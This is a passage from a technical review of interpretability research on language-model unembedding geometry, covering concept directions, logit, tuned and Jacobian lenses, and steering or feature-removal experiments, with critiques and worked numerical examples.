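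Concept directions leaned further towards low variance than random directions of the same length in only 13 of the 17 models. The average gap was 0.082. The four exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, and nine of the other 13 are Qwen models. The pattern holds for four developers' models and fails for three developers' models, so it is too early to call it a general property of transformers.

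Subtraction might also produce the effect by itself, since it cancels whatever the two words' states have in common. Acharya and colleagues tried to rule this out with the SAE features and probes, which don't involve subtracting states. Both scored below zero, but the researchers compared these scores only with zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random directions −0.175. SAE features scored between −0.19 and −0.28, which is within the range for random directions. These results therefore don't rule out an artefact of subtraction, and they would need to be compared with the same random baseline as the mean differences.

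### Row contrasts

Acharya and colleagues compared row contrasts with 1,000 random pairs of tokens in each of four models.

| Model | Random pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | +0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | +0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | +0.073 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | +0.056 |

The difference is consistent and highly significant in each of the four models. Concept contrasts averaged +0.090 across 11 models, but only these four have a random baseline.

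Random pairs score lower than expected. Σ describes how the rows spread, so the difference between two random rows should, on average, have energy in proportion to the variance and score about zero. The scores are lower probably because Acharya and colleagues' standard version of Σ doesn't subtract the mean row, which adds to the largest eigenvalues but cancels in every contrast. If the mean row made up 20% of the total, it would lower the score by about 0.10. It would lower the scores of concept pairs too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two columns.

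Word choice might explain part of it, because the concept pairs consist of ordinary words, while random tokens include word fragments, code and rare characters. Pairing the concept words at random would be a better control. All four models have tied weights, so the test needs repeating on models with untied weights.

### Do the layers rotate concepts into quiet directions?

Some of the evidence for rotation comes from measurements at different depths. The average deviation of the mean differences was −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 after the first transformer layer, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end.

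Acharya and colleagues used the same eigenvectors at every depth, so the random baseline is also constant. Their averages imply that it is about −0.20. Concept directions therefore start much closer to the high-variance eigenvectors than random directions do, reach roughly the random level after one layer, and end somewhat farther away than random directions. The loss of the initial alignment accounts for about 70% of the total change. That alignment is expected in a tied model, because the embedding-layer difference between two single-token words is their row contrast.

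The rest of the change, from the random level into the low-variance directions, is what needs explaining. The causal account offers a simple explanation. Under its assumptions, s = Σ⁻¹r, up to length. If λ is the eigenvalue for u, then the energy of s along u is proportional to

(r · u)² / λ²

so the mapping shrinks the high-variance parts of r and enlarges the low-variance parts. With Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the row contrast (1, 0.5) has the partner (0.25, 2). The share of energy on the low-variance axis goes from 20% to 98%, and the Gini deviation from −0.07 to −0.46. Nothing has moved between layers here, since r and s both belong to the same point in the network.

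This link between the two kinds of direction is a standard part of the theory. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the causal inner product as a way to unify three definitions of linear representation, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how separable concepts are. But Acharya and colleagues don't test whether it accounts for their result.

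For eight models, Acharya and colleagues give the share of variance in the top and bottom tenths of the eigenvectors, which allows a rough check. Concept contrasts score close to zero, so we can assume that their energy is proportional to λ, which makes their partners' energy proportional to 1/λ. If we treat the spectrum as three blocks (top tenth, middle and bottom tenth), we can estimate how far the partners should score below random directions. The table shows five of the models.

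| Model | Derived gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.11 | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.11 | no gap in this direction |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | no gap in this direction |

The three blocks are crude, so the close match for two of the Qwen models may be partly luck. Still, without any rotation, the mapping predicts an effect of about the right size in the Qwen models. Neither the mapping nor the rotation account explains why Llama and Mistral differ.

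The vectors also represent different things. In the causal account, s separates contexts in which the model is about to produce a male word from those in which it is about to produce a female one. Acharya and colleagues' mean differences compare states after the model has processed "king" or "queen", when it is predicting the next token. The person's sex may matter little for that token but a lot for a pronoun ten words later. It would then be useful to store this information where it hardly affects the current logits, and low-variance directions change the logits least. This explanation resembles the rotation account, but it concerns when the information is useful and applies to grammar as much as to meaning.

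One could distinguish between these explanations by computing Σ⁻¹r for each concept and measuring its cosine with two sets of mean differences, one from contexts just before the word and one from states just after it. If the causal account is right, the first set should have higher cosines.

### Quiet in one context, loud in another

Whether a direction is loud or quiet also depends on which version of the matrix is used. Whitening the rows and adjusting the hidden states to match would make all directions equally loud. Acharya and colleagues used the matrix as stored, and folding in the gains could change their numbers.

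A more basic difficulty is that Σ counts every token once, however unlikely it is in the text at hand. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, replace it with the covariance of the rows weighted by the model's current probabilities. If β is a probe's weight vector, a small step Δh that shifts the average row in the direction of β satisfies

Cov(w | h) Δh = ε β

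where ε is a small number. They prove that following such steps reaches a chosen probe score with the least possible change to the output distribution, as measured by KL divergence. This is the Σ⁻¹ mapping with a covariance that depends on the context.

The difference can be large. In the original three-token example, the rows' variance is 0.89 along the axis that separates "apple" from the other tokens and 0.67 along the king–queen axis. With h = (2, 0.5), "apple" has a probability below 1% and the weighted variances are 0.03 and 0.78, so the axis with more variance in the vocabulary has less in this context. The mapping can even fail. If the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", the weighted covariance has no variance along the contrast between "father" and "mother", so no small step can produce the required change.

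Under the same theory, a probe's weights are a row-side object because they are used to read hidden states. Probes should therefore behave more like row contrasts than like the mean differences Acharya and colleagues grouped them with. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored closer to zero (−0.185) than the mean differences (−0.272). In Llama-3.2-3B, the two scores were nearly equal (−0.167 for the probes and −0.159 for the mean differences). Two models are too few to settle this, especially since regularisation also affects the direction of a probe's weights.

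### Does grammar occupy the loud directions?

Acharya and colleagues propose that grammar takes up the high-variance directions, leaving the rest for meaning. To test this, they trained classifiers to recognise 13 parts of speech from hidden states in 500 English sentences. One classifier used only the part of each state along the top tenth of the eigenvectors of Σ, and another used only the part along the bottom tenth.

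| Model | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% |

The top tenth did better than the bottom tenth in six of the eight models, and the bottom tenth did better in both Qwen2.5 models. On Chinese text, the bottom tenth did better in both models tested, including Qwen3-4B, where the top tenth had done better in English. Where the top tenth did better, its lead was at most 5.2 percentage points, and a random tenth did about as well as the bottom tenth. The full states gave 78–86%. Part-of-speech information seems to be spread over the whole residual stream, with slightly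 more in the top or bottom tenth depending on the model and the language.

The main results also count against the proposal that grammar occupies the high-variance directions. Sixteen of the 27 concepts are grammatical, including ten about verb forms, and they leaned towards low variance about as much as the semantic ones did. If the proposal were right, the difference between "walk" and "walked" should lie in high-variance directions. Classifying parts of speech is different from contrasting verb forms, but both are about grammar, so the proposal should apply to both.

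### The row of the predicted token

Σ gives one set of axes for the whole vocabulary. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, instead measured hidden states relative to a single row, that of the token the model currently predicts. The study covers 18 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and works in three steps:

1. Remove the part of each state that lies along the predicted token's row.
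2. Find the directions in which the remainders vary most from prompt to prompt, and set them aside as the first group.
3. Do the same with what is left to get a second group. Everything else forms the complement.

On short questions with one-token answers, the first group averaged about 4 effective dimensions and the second about 10.5 across ten instruction-tuned models. The effective dimension count is higher when variance is spread more evenly across directions. Adding the predicted row brings the total to fewer than 20. This total didn't grow with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda interprets this as a narrow interface between the state and the matrix.

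The measurement doesn't establish that the interface is narrow. Both groups consist of directions orthogonal to the predicted row, chosen for how much they vary between prompts. But moving along a direction orthogonal to that row can still change the prediction. In the three-token example, the model predicts "king", whose row is (1, 1). Moving h along the orthogonal direction (1, −1) doesn't change the logit of "king" but raises that of "queen", and a large enough move makes "queen" the top token.

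The count also depends on the prompts. The 224 questions were only 14 underlying questions, each in 16 versions. On open-ended story openings, the first group alone averaged 13.6 effective dimensions and reached 23.4 in one model. In a later post, Guda reports that rewording the questions barely changed the count, but adding more distinct items raised it substantially. He also notes that a measurement across prompts can't show how many dimensions the model uses in a single pass.

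Guda also found that the predicted row lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, averaged over depth. These angles are close to chance or slightly smaller, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from any one axis and 87 degrees from a subspace of 12 axes. They are therefore little evidence for Guda's interpretation that models keep the prediction separate from other activity. At the final layer, the angle fell to about 73 degrees on the short questions, so the row and the main axes become more aligned as the model reaches its final prediction.

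In the complement, prompts from the same group were usually less alike than prompts from different groups. Guda doesn't explain this surprising result, but it may follow from the method. If the first two groups of directions capture most of what the prompts in a group share, the complement contains each prompt's deviation from its group average. These deviations add up to zero within a group, so on average they must point away from one another. For 16 prompts with deviations of equal length, the average cosine within the group would be −1/15, compared with about zero between groups. Removing more high-variance directions should strengthen the effect, and when Guda did so, it appeared in all 30 combinations of model and prompt set instead of 27.

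Guda uses the row for "Paris" as a reference direction and doesn't assume that the concept of Paris lies along it. The model's top prediction is "Paris" when that token's logit is higher than all the others, which depends on the state's position relative to many rows. Guda's caution about the row is consistent with the difference between r and s, although Guda didn't look for a separate direction that carries the concept.

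### When layers write into the leading directions

The layers' weights offer another way to compare the residual stream with the unembedding matrix W_U, because attention and feed-forward blocks read from the stream through some weight matrices and write to it through others. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured how much of each weight matrix lies in the "prediction subspace", the 50 directions along which W_U changes the logits most. They divided this share by the share expected by chance, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

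In Pythia-410M, the write matrices started at 1.00 and had reached only 1.05 by step 256. They rose to 2.52 at step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 by the end of training. They also rose and then fell in OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B. Pythia-410M's peak falls within the period when He and colleagues found that other Pythia models' unembedding matrices changed most, so the matrix and the layers that write to it seem to develop together.

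The gradients help explain the timing. A training step changes a write matrix along the gradients that reach its output, and a read matrix along the states that enter it. At the final hidden state, the gradient is a sum of unembedding rows, each weighted by the error in its token's probability. Early in training, many of these errors probably concern which tokens are common, and frequency lies mostly along the top directions of the unembedding matrix. Once the model has learned the frequencies, the remaining errors concern choices between particular tokens. The measurements are consistent with this account. The overlap between the main gradient directions and the prediction subspace peaked at 0.242 at step 1,000, about five times chance, and was only about 0.07 in further training from the final checkpoint.

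Later training changes this arrangement little. Across 14 comparisons between base models and their fine-tuned versions, the changes to the write matrices scored 1.10 in the prediction subspace. Changes to the query and key matrices, which read from the stream, scored 2.08 in the main directions of their own inputs. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, even a score of 2 means that only 2.4% of the change lies in the 50 chosen directions. The objective of the later training seems to matter less than its timing. The one clear exception was a version of Mistral-7B trained to produce text embeddings, whose write matrices scored 1.71.

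Ruscio and Thompson also measured the hidden states themselves and found that, in the middle layers of trained autoregressive transformers, about 15–16% of the states' energy was in the prediction subspace, compared with 1.6% in an untrained one. This is consistent with the finding that concepts avoid the loud directions, because a hidden state can have much of its length in those directions while the difference between two words' states has very little there. A whole state includes a large component that it shares with most other states, and Cho and colleagues' edits suggest that part of this component lies along the frequency direction. Subtracting the state for "king" from the state for "queen" removes the shared component.

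## What does reading intermediate layers through the matrix show?

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix to the output of the last layer, but researchers can apply it to the residual stream at any layer, using methods called lenses. A lens turns an intermediate state into a ranking of tokens. For a question about the animal that spins webs, for example, it might rank "spider" near the top. How far we can trust the ranking depends on whether directions in the matrix mean the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end.

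### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It treats the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, h_ℓ, as if it had come from the last layer:

score of v at layer ℓ = w_v · norm(h_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, including its gains. The method needs no training.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, read GPT2-XL's intermediate layers through the unembedding matrix for the text "Elon Musk was born in", which the model continues with "South Africa". The first trace of the answer was "Cape", probably from "Cape Town", which entered the top ten tokens at layer 39. "South" became the top token at layer 42. The researchers then used ROME, a method for editing single facts, to change the weights so that the model answered "Germany", which became the top token at layer 24. They conclude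 that the model processes the inserted fact differently from facts it learned in training.

This comparison of layers assumes that layers 24 and 39 use the same coordinates as the last layer. There is some reason to expect this, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. But what the layers add could still amount to a rotation. In the three-token example, suppose the state after a middle layer is (0.5, −2) and the remaining layers give it a quarter turn, to the familiar h = (2, 0.5). Ignoring normalisation, the scores are:

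| Token | Row | Logit lens at the middle layer | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| queen | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| apple | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −2 |

The lens ranks "queen" first, although the state contains everything needed to produce "king".

Small trained models seem to rotate their states between layers. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters and fitted a rotation between layers using ordinary token states. The same rotation predicted how the arrangement of concepts moved from layer to layer, with an R² of 0.93. In larger models, the logit lens, which reads intermediate layers through the unembedding matrix, works better for some models than for others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions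 for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models.

### Two ways to correct the coordinates

Their alternative, the tuned lens, transforms the state before applying the matrix:

score of v at layer ℓ = w_v · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. Training adjusts them so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output, while the model stays fixed. In the example, A_ℓ could learn the quarter turn. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

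However, this training encourages the map to predict the final output from any correlated information in the state, even information that later layers never use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that, on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. They found even the plain logit lens more useful for seeing such steps.

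Their own method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to a middle state affect the end of the network. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which records how much each coordinate of the output moves when each coordinate of the input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

score of v at layer ℓ = w_v · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_final is the last residual-stream vector before normalisation. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. Because the average includes later positions, a word can score highly if the state makes the model more likely to output it at some point, even if it isn't the next token. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

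Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one lens vector per token at each layer. If J_ℓ is the quarter turn from the example, the lens vector for "king" is (1, −1), which is also the unembedding row for "queen". So the direction that represents a token in a middle layer may be very different from that token's unembedding row.

When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 processed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate results. "21" became the top-ranked token first, then "42", and "49" only in the last layers. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network and switched to the next token in the last few layers. The logit lens closely matched the Jacobian lens near the end and recovered much of the same content earlier, though less reliably. The coordinates therefore seem to change somewhat between layers, but not completely.

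### The J-space and how much it covers

Gurnee and colleagues use the lens vectors to define the J-space. A vector belongs to the J-space at a given layer if it is a sum of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so without a limit on how many are used, they could combine to produce almost any state. The J-space is therefore not an ordinary subspace, such as the one spanned by the top 50 singular directions of the matrix.

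To measure the J-space's contents, the researchers rebuilt states from more and more lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors at this point was about 25. The lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the states' variance than the same number of random directions, so most of the residual stream's content lies outside the J-space.

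The main evidence that this small part matters is that swapping coordinates within it changes the model's answers. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping only the state's coordinates along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps gave the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

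They also built concept vectors from average hidden states, without using the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. In one test, they asked the model to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport. In another, they used two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| What was swapped | New item reached the top five | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
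|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |

The remainder accounted for about 93% of the variance in the naming test and 85–90% in the two-step test. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values reduced the remainder's success rate on two-step questions from 28% to 6%.

The naming result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The two-step result is more informative because the lens vector for "ant" is built to promote the word "ant", and it promotes "6" only if later layers use it to compute the number of legs. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer directly, so the "ant" vector doesn't seem to work merely by containing a little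 of "6".

Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position affected some tasks more than others. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage barely changed.

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's current task, so a reading alone doesn't show that the model is using the concept for that task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

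The lens is also limited by its vocabulary, because it gives one vector per token and many concepts need several tokens. Swaps were least reliable for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the number tokens' vectors may be a poor match for how the model represents those numbers.

### Reading weights as tokens

An analyst can pass a model's weights through the unembedding matrix in the same way. A neuron with output vector u and activation m adds m(w_v · u) to the score of token v, provided nothing later changes its contribution. Since w_v · u depends only on the weights, an analyst can rank the vocabulary for every neuron without running the model on any text.

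Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tried this on GPT-2 and on WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer and asked graduate students in language technology to look for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens.

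| Share of top tokens that fitted a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron vectors | 37% | 55% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% |

Random vectors carry no information about concepts, so their patterns must come from the matrix or from people's readiness to see patterns. The matrix can produce patterns because rows of related tokens point in similar directions, so even a random vector will sometimes pick out several of them. These effects could account for over two-fifths of the GPT-2 result. They could account for much less of it when only patterns of meaning are counted, since those covered 24.9% of the tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors.

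The random vectors had the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, but not necessarily the same preferred directions. Real neurons may write more to the matrix's leading directions, which tend to collect related tokens anyway. Random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones would therefore have been a stricter baseline. Geva and colleagues did show that some neurons affect outputs in the way their tokens suggest, because increasing the weight of ten of them reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%.

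According to *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023), Dar and colleagues (2022) extended the idea by interpreting other weights through the vocabulary, which they also used to translate between the internal spaces of different models. Millidge and Black (2022) applied the idea to attention heads. A head's value and output weights together form a matrix that determines what the head adds to the residual stream. They found that the singular vectors of this matrix gave more readable tokens than its rows and columns did.

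Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, applied Millidge and Black's method to heads in Llama 2-7B that were especially important for code. One singular direction of such a head promoted "iOS", "Xcode", "Apple" and "iPhone". These tokens fit the kind of text the head was active on, which gives the interpretation some independent support. But these are selected examples, and the comparison has no random baseline like the one Geva and colleagues used.

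Projecting weights in this way makes the same assumption as the logit lens and ignores what later layers do with the vector. It can also miss effects that act through the final normalisation, as with the entropy neurons. Multiplying a neuron's vector by J_ℓ before applying the matrix would correct for the average effect of later layers, but the method would then no longer use the weights alone.

Attention may be harder to interpret this way than feed-forward blocks, based on results from Oskin's small models. Oskin converted each block's output into token scores and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final logits. The angle for attention was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55.

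Angles near 90 degrees show that attention's outputs mostly don't resemble the final prediction. They don't show that the matrix discards what attention writes, as Oskin concludes. In the three-token example, the final logits are (2.5, 1.5, −2), and adding (−0.5, 3) to h changes them by (2.5, −3.5, 0.5). That change is orthogonal to the final logits, yet it raises the logit of "king" relative to that of "queen" by 6.

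An intervention gives better evidence that this separation is useful. Rotating the vectors that attention mixes 10 degrees towards the model's output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as rotating them the same amount in random directions. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each position kept its own vector instead of mixing it with others. According to Oskin, if attention carried its information in the output directions, averaging across positions would blur their predictions together. The ratio was only 16 for a 40-degree rotation, and the test covered five small models with tied weights.

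### The text used to fit a lens changes the reading

Every lens score combines the state h_ℓ, the map T_ℓ that carries it to the end of the network, and the token's row w_v.

score of v at layer ℓ = w_v · T_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The model and the prompt determine the state, and training determines the row, but the analyst chooses the map. He et al. tested how much this choice matters by fitting each Jacobian lens to 100 web texts in a single language, then applying the lenses to the same states from 80 prompts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the Chinese-fitted lens gave the city's Chinese name.

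They also decomposed the score of each lens's top token into the row features they had learned from the unembedding matrix and recorded which feature contributed most. The table gives results for four layers of each model in order of depth (21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen; 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral-3-8B).

| Lenses compared | Different top token | Same dominant row feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80%, 66%, 51%, 62% | 26%, 70%, 75%, 70% |
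| Qwen, English and German | 80%, 78%, 50%, 29% | 36%, 63%, 81%, 80% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100%, 85%, 66%, 64% | 44%, 78%, 76%, 66% |
| Ministral, two sets of English texts | 8%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 96%, 98%, 98%, 99% |
| Ministral, two sets of Chinese texts | 10%, 6%, 2%, 5% | 84%, 95%, 99%, 99% |

The same-language comparisons are a strong control because choosing different texts at random changed the top token in at most 10% of cases. Sample size doesn't explain the effect in Qwen either, since lenses fitted to 300 texts disagreed about as often. The type of lens also mattered in Qwen, where a Jacobian lens and a ridge-regression lens related to the tuned lens disagreed on 49–92% of prompts, even though both were fitted to English.

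The 81% for English and German includes prompts on which both lenses gave the same token. The top tokens differed on half the prompts at that layer, and the lenses must have shared the dominant feature on at least 62% of those. Over all four layers, when the English and Chinese lenses gave different tokens, they shared the dominant feature in 44% of cases in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral.

The English and Chinese lenses also agree across their full sets of feature contributions, with an average cosine of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for different concepts from the same type of task. Two lenses fitted to the same language in Ministral had a cosine of 0.98–0.99, so the text used for fitting also changes how much each feature contributes.

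The top token can change while the dominant feature stays the same. For example, suppose the row for "London" is (1, 1) and the row for its Chinese name is (1, −1), where the first coordinate represents the city and the second the language. The middle state is (1, 0), which specifies the city but no language.

| Lens fitted to | State after the map | Score of "London" | Score of the Chinese name |
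|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The city feature contributes 1 to the winning score in both cases, twice as much as language. A Jacobian lens could behave like this because its derivatives record how later layers respond in the texts used to fit it. In English text, those layers would tend to turn information about a city into English words. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

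### Do multilingual models think in English?

If a lens shows English words in the middle layers when a model answers a Chinese question, one possible explanation is that the model works in English and translates the result. He and colleagues cite Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut and colleagues (2025) as work that uses token predictions to investigate this question.

Gurnee and colleagues support this view with an intervention as well as a reading. When they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the lens vectors for the English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's Chinese answer from "big" to "long". They conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English".

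The results from He and colleagues undermine the argument from the reading, because the language of the tokens can reflect the text used to fit the lens. On 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen, the most common script across the layers was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one, although the states were the same. This happened less often with 300 fitting texts, and never on control prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns written identically in both languages. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it uses no fitting text, but it could show English words because the middle layers' coordinates happen to be closer to the English rows of the matrix.

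The swap is stronger evidence because it changed the model's output. It shows that the direction associated with the English word "big" affects the Chinese answer, but not that the direction is specific to English. In the London example, the English-fitted lens vector for "London" has a component along the city coordinate, so moving the state along that vector would change the city in any language. The swap would therefore work even in a model whose middle layers represent London, or largeness, independently of language. The lens also showed the word "Chinese" in the antonym example, which would fit a model that stores the concept and the output language separately.

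The two groups also studied different models, and He and colleagues used at most 300 fitting texts instead of 1,000. Repeating the swap with a lens fitted to Chinese would be a more direct test. If the Chinese lens vectors changed the answer just as well, there would be little reason to call the computation English. Another test would be to split the lens vector for "big" into the part it shares with the Chinese word's vector and the part that differs, then swap each part separately. If the model computes in English, the English-specific part should account for a substantial share of the effect.

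## Does the model use the directions found in the matrix?

Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed a model's answer about legs, but those vectors depend on both the unembedding matrix and how the later layers respond. The result therefore doesn't show whether the layers respond to directions taken from the matrix alone. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the model's internal state, and what they can learn depends on where in the network they intervene.

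### Why the layer matters

Adding a vector a to the final hidden state changes the logit of token v by

(h + a) · w_v − h · w_v = a · w_v

The state h cancels, so the change is the same in every context, and anyone can compute it from the matrix without running the model. Success at this point is therefore evidence about the matrix's rows, but it doesn't show whether the model's layers use the directions.

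Now suppose someone adds a after a middle layer. The residual stream carries a to the end, and the later layers may also respond to it by writing something different. If Δ is the total change in what they write, then, ignoring normalisation, the logit changes by

a · w_v + Δ · w_v

The first term is the direct effect, with the same algebra as before. Only the second term depends on the later layers. An effect from a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a direction, because the vector a could pass through the remaining layers without affecting what they compute and act only at the end. The spider experiment mostly avoids this problem, because the top answer became "6" and not "ant".

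### Steering the final hidden state

Park and colleagues intervened on the final hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B. They found it hard to construct pairs of prompts that differed in only one concept, so they multiplied the row-side direction r by Σ⁻¹ to get its hidden-state partner s. They used ChatGPT to write contexts in which the next word should be "king", such as "Long live the", and added s, scaled by up to 0.4, to the hidden state.

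| Direction added | Log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Log-odds of "King" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| male⇒female | rise | stay about the same |
| lower⇒upper case | stay about the same | rise |
| French⇒Spanish | stay about the same | stay about the same |

The male⇒female vector also changed which words ranked highest. After "Long live the", "Queen" overtook "king" at a strength of 0.1, and "king" had left the top five by 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at 0.3 was "woman", with "queen" second.

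All of these changes are dot products between s and the rows. The log-odds of "King" over "king", for example, change in proportion to

s · (w_King − w_king) = rᵀΣ⁻¹(w_King − w_king)

This is the inner product of the male⇒female direction with one capitalisation contrast, which is nearly the same quantity as in the heatmap of 351 concept pairs. The intervention therefore mostly measures the same orthogonality again. Testing more contexts adds little, because the log-odds start at different values but shift by the same amount. The experiment does show that the vector is selective enough to control the next word, which is useful, and Park and colleagues don't claim more than this.

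Steering through the output embeddings, by changing the rows instead of the state, has the same limitation. Suppose someone multiplies every row by I + εB, where I is the identity matrix, B is a learned matrix and ε sets the strength. Then

h · (I + εB)w_v = (I + εBᵀ)h · w_v

so the edit is equivalent to a linear change to the final hidden state. Unlike a fixed vector, this change depends on h, so its effect varies with the context. But it still happens after all the layers have finished. In a tied model, making the same edit to the shared matrix would also change the inputs, and its effects would be harder to interpret.

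### Removing a row feature from the state

*Sparse Readout Prism* includes a removal test at the same point in the network. For about 260 contrasts in each of six models, He and colleagues took the ten row features that contributed most to the difference between two logits. They removed each feature's direction d (scaled to length 1) from the state passed to the unembedding matrix and measured how far the difference fell:

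h′ = h − (h · d)d

If features acted independently, the drop would equal the feature's contribution. The contributions correlated strongly with the drops, with an r² between 0.83 and 0.93. The slope was close to 1 in Ministral-3-8B and the two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, but between 1.3 and 1.7 in the three Qwen3.5 models, where the drop from removing a direction was usually larger than the feature's contribution.

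The extra drop comes from directions that overlap. Suppose the contrast is the sum of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is (2, 1). Each feature contributes 2 to a total of 4. Removing the first direction changes h to (0, 1), and the total falls to 0.8. The drop is 3.2 instead of 2 because the second feature's contribution also depends on the first coordinate. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, He and colleagues attribute 0.68 of the slope to such overlap and −0.02 to the reconstruction residual. A feature's contribution is therefore its share of the score under one particular dictionary, and removing its direction can lower the score by much more than that share.

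The control is weak because He and colleagues drew the comparison features at random from the whole dictionary. Many of those features have a coefficient of zero in the contrast, so their contributions had little chance of predicting anything. Active features with smaller contributions would be a fairer comparison.

None of this required running the layers again. In a spot check of 100 removals in each of two models, scoring the changed state directly gave the same drops as the formula to within 0.0000005 logits. The check shows that the formula calculates the drops accurately, a claim He and colleagues limit to scoring at the selected state.

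They also used row features to suppress a category of words. They chose features using five profanities, subtracted the features' directions from the final hidden state, and tested the edit on other profanities. In all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had scored the profanity above an alternative word, the edit reversed the order. Lowering the scores of the original five words necessarily changed none of the 23 cases, because it can't affect the odds between two other words.

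The average of the five rows is a more demanding baseline. He and colleagues compared it with the dictionary's features at four levels of edit strength, and at each level the edits changed the full output distribution by about the same amount. In Qwen3.5-2B, the features lowered the probability of the profanities by 3.2 to 8.7 percentage points more than the average row did. In Qwen3.5-0.8B and 9B, the average row did better at all four levels. The rows share something that generalises to new words in the category, but a dictionary isn't always the best way to extract it.

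### Eight features for choosing "is" or "are"

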